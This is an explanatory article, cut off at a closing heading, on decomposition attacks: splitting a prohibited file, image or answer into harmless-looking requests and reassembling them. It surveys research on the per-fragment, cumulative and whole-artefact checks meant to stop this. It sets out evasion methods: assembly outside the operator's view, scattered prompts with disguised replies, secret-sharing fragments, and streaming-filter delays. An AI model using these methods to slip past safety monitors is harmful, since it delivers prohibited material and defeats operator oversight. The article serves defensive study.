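# Harmful files and images delivered in fragments: how divided requests pass safety checks and how they are detected

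## What it means to deliver an artefact in fragments

Companies that run AI models, host files or carry messages usually inspect the material they handle and refuse what their rules prohibit. Someone who wants to obtain or send prohibited material can try to do so in pieces that each look acceptable, then assemble them. The result may be a program, a document, a picture or a series of pictures. When the pieces are requests to an AI model, researchers call the method a *decomposition attack*. The attacker divides a prohibited task into separately acceptable requests and combines the answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described the method as "Mosaic Prompts" in *LLM Censorship*, and pointed to a forerunner in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison a human being by each performing a step that looks innocent to them.

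### A poster in twelve tiles

A theatre stores the poster for an unannounced production in an online picture service and tells the operator not to release it to anyone before the announcement. A printer's assistant who wants a copy asks the service for a small rectangle from the top left corner of the poster, then for the rectangle beside it, and so on through four rows of three. One rectangle shows grey sky, another the curve of a letter, and another half a lamp. He then joins the twelve images edge to edge to reproduce the whole poster.

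In this case the operator could lock the file. A service that generates text or pictures on demand often has no file to lock, so suppose that the operator relies on inspecting requests and outputs, as such services do.

The poster is the *artefact*, the finished thing that does the harm. Each tile is a *fragment*, one piece of an artefact that somebody requests, produces or sends separately. A *part check* is a safety decision based on one request or one output alone, so a part check of the tile of grey sky would find only sky. A *whole check* examines the assembled artefact and would identify the poster immediately, but only if the assembled poster were submitted to it. A *cumulative check* examines the current fragment together with the earlier ones. An employee who kept a copy of every tile on a table, in the order of the requests, would be making a cumulative check and would probably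 recognise the poster well before the twelfth tile.

### From division to assembly

Delivering an artefact in fragments begins with a plan for dividing it. Glukhov and colleagues write the prohibited text *w* as *w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}), where the *e*'s are permitted expressions and *S* is the structure that turns them into *w*. For the poster, *S* is the grid that fixes where each tile goes. The assistant has to provide this grid himself, since the service supplies only the tiles.

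That requirement rules out many divisions that seem possible in theory. For example, a person gains nothing by requesting a prohibited text one letter at a time. Any useful service must output single letters, but a person who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. The tiles are different because the assistant can draw the grid without knowing what the poster looks like. A division is useful when the fragments contain knowledge the person lacks and the plan requires only knowledge he has.

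Next, somebody requests or sends the fragments, whether in one conversation or over several weeks, and from one account or several. A theatre employee who already has the poster, for example, could mail it out tile by tile, past a filter that checks for the complete picture. The number of pieces can be small. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a sequence of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful aim, although none does so alone. The harmful examples in its test collection have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven.

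The operator then checks each fragment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes how this works in a live image service. A language model first compares the request with the company's policy. A second model, the monitor, examines the text and any pictures the user has supplied, then examines the finished image before the user sees it. A violation at any of these points stops the process. As the card describes them, these live steps all apply to the production of one image, so if the user requests a tile, the "final" image is the tile, and inspecting it is still a part check. The card also describes a slower review of conversations after they take place, which comes closer to a cumulative check. The company uses this review against biological misuse, and it can lead to the suspension of an account.

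Last, somebody combines the pieces. The place where this happens decides what the operator has any chance of noticing.

### Where the pieces come together

The *assembly point* may be in the conversation itself. After the twelfth tile, the assistant asks the service to join all twelve into one picture. The operator then has every fragment in order in a single history, and the complete poster reaches the output check before it reaches the user. The operator can run both a cumulative check and a whole check, so if the poster gets out, the operator either did not run them or ran bad ones.

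Assembly can also take place in a shared workspace, such as a folder or a code repository. One task leaves a fragment in the folder, and a later task, perhaps in a new conversation, picks it up. This arrangement has become common with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use tools such as databases and file stores. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a set of test tasks for agents in which the steps can run in separate conversations, with no shared history, and pass results through files. An operator who reads only the messages sees a series of small, unconnected jobs. A check for the complete artefact therefore has to inspect the folder, and do so again whenever the contents change. If the folder belongs to a customer or another company, the model's operator may see only the files that each task opens.

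The third possibility is that the attacker assembles the artefact outside the service. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes this as its standard case. The attacker uses a provider's capable model, which has safeguards, and a weaker model without safeguards that runs on the attacker's own computer. The capable model answers harmless-looking questions as independent queries, and the weaker model combines the answers. The provider never receives the assembled artefact, so it cannot check the whole artefact, however good its software is. It can only run a cumulative check, which requires a record of past queries and answers under a stable account or other identifier. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker may respond by changing accounts.

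### What a fragment can be

Some fragments mean nothing alone, such as a tile of grey sky, a single letter or a short run of bits. A check that examines each fragment separately has little content to judge. But these fragments are useless until they are joined, so the pattern of requests can look suspicious. Few honest customers want one twelfth of a picture, and fewer still request all twelve parts in reading order.

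The assistant could instead have heard the poster described and asked the service for a drawing of a lighthouse at dusk, an alphabet in narrow capitals, a border of rope and an empty layout for a sheet of that size. Each of these fragments is a working component that would also suit other, ordinary posters. A sailing club may well ask for a lighthouse at dusk on the same day, and an operator who refuses all such requests would refuse the club too. The club's request is a *matched benign request*, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same thing that the attacker needs as a fragment.

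Components of this kind are hard to object to individually. Kothamasu and colleagues built harmful test tasks from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. They required that each whole task be harmful, that it need several dependent steps, that no step be a harmful instruction by itself, and that a weak model without safeguards be unable to complete the whole task. They then gave the individual steps to three guard models (language models that companies train to label text as safe or unsafe) without showing them the parent task or the neighbouring steps. The guard models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the steps benign. This was expected, since the steps were designed to be harmless in isolation, but it also suggests how little evidence of harm is available to a check that sees only one step.

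Finally, a fragment may be a complete image or text, understandable on its own, where the harm lies in its relation to the others. Suppose one photograph shows a colleague beside a full biscuit tin, and a second shows the same colleague smiling beside the empty tin. A viewer who sees both will probably infer that the colleague ate the biscuits, though neither photograph suggests this alone. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies series of ordinary-looking pictures that express hatred of a group only when viewed in order. The viewer makes the connection without joining the pictures edge to edge, so a safety check that places them side by side must still determine what the sequence implies.

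### Persuasion and divided prompts

A user can also persuade a chatbot, over several messages, to release the whole poster in reply to a request that it would have refused at the outset. This resembles a decomposition attack because it takes several turns. But the last request is itself prohibited and the output is the complete artefact, so a part check on that one output has all the information it needs. Leng and colleagues likewise distinguish their image series from earlier attacks that alter a single picture step by step until it is hateful.

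Brown and colleagues measured this difference by mapping how a small open model, Llama-3-8B, represents prompts internally. Prompts meant to trick a model into answering a prohibited question lay close to openly prohibited questions. The sub-questions of a decomposition attack mostly lay among harmless ones, and they looked more harmless when the attacker cut the task into more pieces.

The assistant might instead divide the prompt, scattering his request for the poster through one long message and leaving the model to piece it together. The model still reads the request as a whole and delivers the answer in one piece. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of this general type got past an earlier generation of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. The remedy was to judge each reply together with the prompt that produced it, after which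 hired testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query. This remedy doesn't help an operator whose customer collects twelve tiles in twelve separate conversations, because no single exchange contains the request for the poster.

### How a classifier decides, and how to score it

A safety classifier is a program, now often a language model, that scores text or images by how suspicious they are. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags anything that reaches it. A flag may lead to a refusal, a closed conversation or human review. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by what material it receives, how often it scores that material, and how it calculates the score. On this description, a part check and a cumulative check can use the same model and threshold but receive different amounts of material.

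*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. Because misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Suppose the picture service delivers 100,000 images in a month, of which 120 are tiles of confidential posters, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 96 tiles but also flags about 1,000 harmless images, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

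This is why operators tend to set the number of false alarms they will accept and then see how much recall they can get within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. That is 500 interruptions per million exchanges instead of 3,800. Pramod and colleagues allow 10% of harmless conversations to be flagged. Within that limit, a monitor that rated the assistant's current action caught 78% of the harmful divided tasks when it saw only the current message, and 94% when it saw the whole conversation so far.

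Recall doesn't measure when a monitor raises a flag. A flag is of little use after the whole poster has been delivered, and a flag on the first patch of sky may interrupt a harmless request. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a window in each harmful conversation, from the assistant's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the overall goal. The monitor with 94% recall placed its first flag inside that window in only 43% of cases, even with a threshold chosen to suit it. Most of the misses were too early. One language model wrote the conversations, so the exact percentages may not hold for real users.

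The *attack success rate* measures results from the attacker's side. For fragments, it should mean the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the complete harmful result, so getting eleven tiles out of twelve does not count as a success. In OpenAI's test of its image service with deliberately difficult prompts, 1.09% of prompts to one version of the model led to a prohibited image being displayed. That is a rate per prompt for single images, so it does not show how often a divided picture would get through.

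If a part check has a 20% chance of catching each tile, independently of the others, all twelve tiles get through in 0.8¹², or about 7%, of attempts. If the assistant may ask once more for each tile the service refuses, and the second decision is independent of the first, the same classifier lets all twelve through in 0.96¹², or about 61%, of attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often can't be compared, because studies choose different harmful goals, allow different numbers of tries, and rely on different, fallible judges of success. They liken this to a medical trial that compares one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. A rate of 65% in one paper and 40% in another may be no evidence of which system is safer.

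## Why checking each fragment is not enough

The calculations for the twelve tiles assumed that the classifier checking each part sometimes misses harmful content. Glukhov and colleagues argue that even if checks on individual parts never made a mistake, they would still let through harmful files and images that had been divided into parts.

### A perfect check on every recipe

A bakery's chat assistant must not give out the recipe for the bakery's best-known cake, which consists of almond sponge, lemon curd and burnt-sugar icing. The bakery teaches all three components in its evening classes, so the assistant gives those recipes to anyone who asks. A rival baker who has eaten the cake asks for the sponge recipe on Monday, the curd on Tuesday and the icing on Wednesday, each time in a new conversation, and can then make the cake.

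Glukhov and colleagues start by assuming that the operator has a clear rule, under which every possible text is either permitted or prohibited, and a check that applies the rule without error. The check passes each permitted text unchanged and replaces each prohibited one with a refusal, so the bakery's check would catch the full cake recipe whenever it appeared in a reply.

They then rely on what philosophers of language call compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. The cake recipe consists of three smaller recipes and the order of the layers.

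The parts also have to be permitted. Single letters always are, but they are useless as fragments, so the argument matters in practice only for artefacts whose parts are large enough to be informative and ordinary enough to be permitted. The cake is one example. A given harmful program or document may or may not be another, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk needs to be judged case by case.

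The argument also assumes that the operator checks each fragment in a separate conversation, without seeing how the fragments fit together, and that the attacker knows how to assemble them and can do so. An attacker who doesn't know how might be able to find out from the model, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. But he would then have to ask what goes into the harmful file or image, and the operator can check that request too. That request would reveal much more about his aim than a request for a single fragment.

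If all these premises hold, the rival gets the prohibited recipe even though the check made no error. The operator has ensured only that each reply is permitted, and a customer may still be able to combine permitted replies into something prohibited.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two AI agents, neither of which can reach a prohibited result alone, can reach it together when the result requires one capability from each. Spera says that the underlying mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of separate permissions for decades. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that if a combination of "skills", which it defines as sets of capabilities, is safe, then each skill in it is safe too, but that skills that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

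Spera also examined 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This structure is therefore common in ordinary work, though the figure does not measure how often such combinations do harm. Spera has a provisional patent on the methods in the paper and therefore has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Permitting less

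In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, even if the operator limits the assistant to answering "yes" or "no", a user can still work out a recipe by asking enough questions, as in the game Twenty Questions. This worst case requires a model that follows elaborate instructions exactly and an operator who places few restrictions on those instructions.

The exception is a model that can only choose from a fixed list of replies approved by the operator, because somebody could in principle inspect every combination in advance. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, and a list of 100 replies contains about 16 billion different sets of seven. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the inspection could require unreasonable resources and that the model would become a large lookup table. A customer asking why her curd split would get help only if somebody had anticipated the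 question.

### The same request from two people

A better classifier does not solve the problem either, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the rival and an evening-class student send the assistant the same sentence asking for lemon curd. A part check examines only that sentence, so it has to treat both requests alike. Its recall on the rival's request therefore equals its false-positive rate on the student's.

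Sun and colleagues allow a defence to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests, and each task in their test collection needs about four fragments. If a check on individual fragments refuses them at the same 1% rate, all four get through in 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of attempts. To stop half of the attempts, the check would have to refuse about 16% of fragments and benign requests alike.

This calculation applies to tasks whose fragments look like ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 91 such tasks, which shows that the problem isn't limited to invented examples such as cakes. They included a task only if a part check ought to allow every one of its fragments, so the collection can't show what share of harmful tasks have this property. They also prove limits for monitors that remember earlier requests. Evidence about frequency is limited. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*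 (2026), which measured gains from combining answers, says that its experiments do not establish how common the practice is in deployment.

### Shares that carry no information

An operator who sees a request for lemon curd can at least infer that the person may be making a lemon dessert, but cryptographers can divide data so that a single fragment reveals nothing. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide data into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them restore it, while *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

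The simplest version splits a secret into two shares, both of which are needed to recover it. For the four-digit secret 1011, four coin tosses give a random first share, here 0110. The second share has a 1 wherever the secret and the first share differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so it is 1101.

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Secret | 1 0 1 1 |
| First share (random) | 0 1 1 0 |
| Second share | 1 1 0 1 |

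Comparing the two shares by the same rule restores the secret. They differ in the first, third and fourth places, which gives 1011.

The first share is a record of coin tosses and has no connection with the secret. The second share was calculated from the secret, but on its own it reveals nothing either. Someone who holds only 1101 can try all sixteen possible secrets. If the secret were 0000, the coin must have produced 1101. If it were 1111, the coin must have produced 0010. Each possible secret fits exactly one sequence of tosses, and all sixteen sequences are equally likely, so seeing 1101 gives the holder no reason to change what he already believed about the secret.

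Shamir extended this to larger groups by hiding the secret in a curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, three to determine a parabola, and so on. One of his examples was a company whose cheques require the cards of any three executives.

A prohibited picture and a holiday snapshot both produce shares that look random, and each possible share is equally likely for either picture. Any classifier that sees one share at a time, however powerful, will therefore flag both kinds equally often. The operator could refuse everything that looks random, but that would also block many ordinary encrypted and compressed files.

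Secret sharing is an extreme case, because the fragments that AI models produce usually carry some information, as a tile showing half a lamp does. Whoever makes the shares must also already have the secret. The method is therefore more useful to the theatre employee, who has a poster and wants to mail it out, than to the printer's assistant, who is trying to obtain one.

### Inferring an answer from many replies

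Most real fragments reveal a little, so they fall between the complete recipe for a layer and the meaningless share. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) built a theory of such fragments in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* by redefining the attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a particular prohibited output, so an inspector can judge whether the attack succeeded by checking each reply on its own. An *inferential adversary* wants to learn something, whether or not any single reply contains it.

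Suppose a theatre's chat assistant knows the title of next season's play and must not reveal it. A journalist asks how long the evening will last, how many actors the company is hiring, whether they need fencing lessons and whether anyone plays a ghost. Each question could come from a caterer, an agent or a parent. Together the answers suggest *Hamlet*, although no reply names the play. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalises a game of this kind, in which an adversary uses only a model's ordinary replies to a limited number of queries to decide whether a statement about a secret is true.

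The quantity to control is then the change in the journalist's beliefs. If *p* is the probability he gave to the correct, prohibited answer before the conversation and *p*′ is the probability afterwards, Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*).

If his confidence in *Hamlet* rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it leaks only about 0.03 bits. Multiplying by *p*′, his new confidence, keeps the leakage small when he still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong and so can't use it.

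The measure counts only movement towards prohibited answers. A reply that wrongly convinced the journalist that the play was *Macbeth* would score as harmless, so an operator could reduce leakage by misleading people. This is a problem because honest users would believe the false replies too.

### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues call a defence an *information censorship mechanism* if it keeps the expected leakage below a chosen limit for any set of *k* questions and every starting belief in a specified collection. They also consider a defence that handles each question separately, as it must if the attacker uses separate conversations. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, then *k* replies leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between replies. This term is zero when the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed. In that case, twenty replies with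 a limit of 0.1 bits each leak at most 2 bits.

The two cryptographic shares show why the second term is necessary. Either share alone leaks nothing, so *k*ε is zero, but together they reveal all four bits of the secret. All four bits come from the dependence between the shares.

A defence that works on one reply at a time can offer a guarantee if it limits how much each reply reveals instead of checking whether the reply is permitted. The guarantee also requires a cap on the number of replies one person can collect, which an attacker with several accounts may be able to exceed.

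*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) relates the amount of information each reply leaks to the number of questions an attacker must ask. Suppose the theatre might be staging any of 1,024 plays, all equally likely, and the journalist accepts a 10% chance of naming the wrong one. By one of the paper's bounds, he needs at least 8 bits of information. He must therefore ask at least 16 questions if each reply leaks half a bit, or at least 160 if each leaks a twentieth of a bit. The bound again assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed.

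### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues gave an example of an information censorship mechanism by adapting a technique that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. The service gives its real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe and useless, such as an empty message. To meet the limit, *t* can be at most the tolerated leakage divided by the most that any question could leak. If the worst question leaks 2 bits and the theatre tolerates 0.1 bits, *t* can be at most 5%.

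Usefulness falls in the same proportion. The caterer who asks when the interval starts gets an empty message nineteen times out of twenty. She can keep asking, but so can the journalist, and each attempt counts toward the question limit.

A better mechanism might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. From a reply, an honest user can learn at most ε, plus whatever the prohibited knowledge leaves open about her question, plus an allowance for replies that push an adversary towards permitted beliefs. Someone who asks which entrance has a ramp can get a full answer, since it has nothing to do with the choice of play. The caterer can learn less, because the time of the interval depends heavily on the play. The limit therefore mainly affects honest people who need the same knowledge as the attacker, and a part check also has trouble telling these people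 apart from him.

An operator would struggle to put real numbers into these formulas. It would have to list the questions it wants nobody to answer, estimate what attackers already believe, and find the most revealing question in any language. The theory is more useful for showing that a guarantee involves a trade-off than for calculating the size of that trade-off for a particular service.

### What part checks still catch

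Permitted replies can be combined into something prohibited, so an operator whose records contain only permitted replies can't conclude that nobody has done this. Checking each fragment is still useful because it stops the rival baker from getting the whole cake recipe in one message. He has to know the layers, collect the pieces and put them together, and if the assistant refuses one of them, he has to find another source or another way to divide the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accepted in their 2023 paper that better detection makes safeguards harder to bypass. They objected to relying on it as the whole defence, and recommended adding access controls and user monitoring.

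Many attempts at division are also clumsy. In the experiments accompanying the 2025 theory, one language model divided multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and asked another model the parts. Safety filters still flagged some of the parts, though less often than they flagged attempts at persuasion. Some parts repeated the original question, and others left out the context needed to answer them. Questions about a single fact often could not be divided usefully, just as "What is the date of the premiere?" cannot. However, the models that divided the questions were small ones from 2024, and the paper predicts that their successors will divide questions better.

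Some divided tasks contain steps that are themselves prohibited. Pramod and colleagues observe that an agent typically commits a lesser harm, such as gaining access to somebody's credentials, several requests before the one that completes the task. This helps to explain why their monitor caught most of the harmful tasks from the current message alone, while guard models passed nearly all of the steps that Kothamasu and colleagues had designed to be harmless in isolation. The success of checking each fragment therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can keep every step harmless.

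## Why checking only the finished whole is not enough

An operator could check only the finished artefact. The bakery's chat assistant would answer any question about sponge, curd or icing, and the bakery would step in only when somebody was about to receive the recipe for the whole cake. Evening-class students would never be refused. This works only if the complete recipe passes through a place where the bakery can inspect it, the check finishes before the customer has the text, and the checker can understand the text and recognise it as prohibited. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others hold.

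### Assembly out of sight

An operator can check a finished file or image only if the fragments are assembled where the operator can see the result. If a user combines them on their own computer, the operator has no finished version to check.

| Assembly point | Part check | Cumulative check | Whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | One request or reply; the last reply may be the complete artefact | Every fragment, in order | The complete artefact |
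| In a shared workspace | One task and the files it opens | Fragments from earlier tasks, if the operator keeps records and can connect them | The artefact, if the operator can open the workspace and inspects it after each change |
| Outside the service | One fragment | Fragments from requests that the operator can trace to the same source | Nothing |

The attacker can usually choose where the pieces are joined. The printer's assistant could ask the picture service to join his twelve tiles, but he can do it himself in a few minutes with any image editor. Checking the finished whole inside the conversation therefore mostly catches people who don't expect the check or who need the model's help to join the pieces.

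An operator can also have every fragment without having the assembled artefact. If somebody leaves the twelve tiles in a shared folder under random names, the operator doesn't know how they were arranged. Twelve tiles are easy to put back in order, but two cryptographic shares are much harder to match, because each looks random and only the right pair produces a picture. A folder of 1,000 such files contains 499,500 possible pairs, and the operator would first have to suspect that any of them belonged together.

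### Verdicts that come too late

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chat services usually display each token as it arrives. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for a service that checks only complete replies. The service can show the text immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check, by which time the user may have read it, or it can make every user wait until the check is finished.

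Cloud companies offer their customers this choice as a setting. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In the default mode, the service scans each chunk of a reply before sending it. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so prohibited text may reach the user before the filter blocks the rest.

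Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version) describes a similar pair of modes. It guarantees that in the faster one the warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is enough room for a short recipe. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The service sends the opening words one token at a time, and the filter then reports protected material in a 991-character stretch that has already been sent. Microsoft limited this mode to approved customers and advised them to build other protections into their applications, such as blanking out flagged text. These protections are little help if the user has saved the text, or if the customer running the application is the attacker.

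Scanning each chunk before release is safer, but it is still weaker than checking the whole reply. Suppose the bakery's chat assistant gives instructions for the sponge, then the curd, then the icing, and only the icing turns the reply into the prohibited recipe. The filter stops the reply at the icing, but the rival already has two of the three components and can ask for the third tomorrow.

A classifier can flag harmful text promptly and correctly, yet the text can still reach the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a version of Anthropic's safeguards for a reward. One participant seemed to have found a method that worked on every test question. An investigation showed that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after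 the flag.

Researchers have tried to shorten the delay by training monitors that judge unfinished replies. Li and colleagues built one that scores each new token and stops the reply after a set number of harmful ones. After reading 18% of a reply on average, it reached an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

This score is limited as evidence about fragments because it doesn't cover replies whose sentences are harmless individually but harmful together. The researchers began with 14,064 harmful replies and kept the 12,837 in which a language model had labelled at least one sentence harmful. Some of the 1,227 they dropped were probably labelling mistakes, but this filter would also have removed any reply that was harmful only because of how its sentences combined.

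Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to predict whether an unfinished reply will become harmful. For each unfinished reply in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored all sixteen with a safety classifier, and trained the monitor to predict the average score. An opening that usually leads to harmful content therefore gets a high score before any of that content appears.

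On a test set of 813 unsafe replies, the monitor flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. An existing monitor, which looks for the point where a reply has already become unsafe, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first harmful sentence, so the user may have read most of that sentence.

In 91% of the test replies, the first harmful sentence was the opening one, but when an artefact is delivered in fragments, the harm appears late or in a different conversation. Forecasting how the current reply will end doesn't help, because a reply that begins with a harmless subject, such as lemon curd, will almost certainly end with it.

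### Replies that make sense only with the request

A journalist sends the theatre's chat assistant a numbered list of ten plays and asks which one will open the season. The assistant replies, "The seventh." A checker that reads only replies detects only two harmless words. A checker that reads only requests could refuse this question because the journalist asked it openly. But if he had also hidden the question well, both checkers might pass their half of the exchange.

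Anthropic's older safeguards split the checking between two classifiers. One judged the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply token by token without seeing the prompt and could stop the model partway through. Sharma and colleagues trained both on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair reduced the success rate of prompts designed to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen the gap between the two classifiers and trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code for the reply.

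Cunningham and colleagues found in further testing that the gap remained. Some attackers scattered a prohibited request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Attackers could also combine the two methods.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*. It judges the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time together with the preceding conversation. They expected this to work better because a model answering a scattered request often has to bring the pieces together in its reply, where the classifier can catch them. They also expected disguised wording to be easier to recognise beside the request that introduced it. They gave the exchange classifier no special training, but took the existing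 type of input classifier and let it read the reply as well.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

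These counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. The exchange classifier also used a larger language model to read replies than the older output classifier did, so some of the improvement may come from its size. The reasons for reading both sides together are convincing on their own, but this comparison doesn't show how much that change contributed.

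### Screening all traffic at low cost

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage design, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to a second check. In their first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

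For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing. Training it raised a problem that affects any monitor of unfinished text. Each training exchange had only one label, but the probe had to give a score at every token. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. They therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that training would not penalize a low score for the harmless opening. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

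In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage combines its score with that of a language-model classifier.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
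| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's 0.05% was measured over a month of live traffic beginning in December 2025. Anthropic's later build of the older pair had already reached 0.073%, so most of the drop from the original safeguards' 0.38% came before the exchange classifier.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. Testers in the bounty programme for the first two-stage version found no such attack either, but experts outside the programme then broke that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. When paid testers find no such attack, that is good evidence that most attackers would struggle, but weaker evidence that the most skilled would.

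### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a scattered request and disguise its reply has less capacity left for answering the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%.

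Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack left the model only slightly better than guessing, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. An attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would gain little from the first. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two results because it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy even less. Neither attack used wording whose meaning depends on the request, so the figures don't show how much that form of disguise would reduce accuracy.

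Someone who splits a task into ordinary questions and asks them in separate conversations avoids this drawback, because the model reads and answers plain language.

### An ordinary-looking whole

The theatre wants to publish the season's complete list of props, which includes a skull, a gravedigger's spade, several fencing foils and a goblet. A member of staff who has never seen *Hamlet* reads the full list, knows who asked for it, and approves it. The list reveals the play only to a reader who knows what the objects have in common, so she misses it even though she saw every item.

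More serious material can get through in the same way. Reviewers can approve a finished program that contains a security hole, and detectors shown a complete series of pictures can miss the insult the pictures convey together.

Automated checks also make many errors when they have the complete text. Kavumba and colleagues compared safety classifiers on six collections of harmful and harmless replies. The best classifier that read complete replies averaged an F1 score of 0.836, compared with 0.819 for their own monitor, which judged the replies as they unfolded. Waiting for the full reply removed only a small part of the error. Some of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful, since the collections came from different research groups.

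A stricter checker that flagged any suspicious combination of words would catch more harmful content, but it would also hold back more harmless content. Kavumba and colleagues also tested their monitor on harmless replies that share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of them.

### When assembly happens inside the service

Checking the finished whole works best when the model, or another tool the operator runs, assembles the pieces and nothing is released until the check is complete. This is partly why an exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the reply, suits scattered prompts. The user can't assemble the answer elsewhere because the model hasn't written it yet.

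A service can hold back images and program files for inspection more easily than chat replies. Chat users notice every pause, but inspecting a finished image before delivering it, as OpenAI's image service does, adds only a few seconds to the wait. In a shared workspace, the operator's last chance to check an assembled file is at the step that sends, publishes or runs it, provided that this step also takes place on the operator's systems.

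Refusing to assemble an artefact achieves much less once the user has the fragments. If the picture service delivers the twelve tiles and then declines to join them, the printer's assistant can print them and glue them together. The refusal matters more to someone who has a dozen working components of a program but doesn't know how to connect them, because he still needs the model for the hardest part of the job.

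## Who divides the task, who answers and who assembles

Someone who has a dozen program components and can't connect them can give them to an unrestricted model on his own computer instead of going back to the service that supplied them. Brown and colleagues treat this arrangement as standard. The local model will usually be less capable, but connecting components may take less skill than writing them. Much of the research on decomposition attacks covers this arrangement, and either the weaker model or a person plans the questions.

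### A capable model and an unrestricted one

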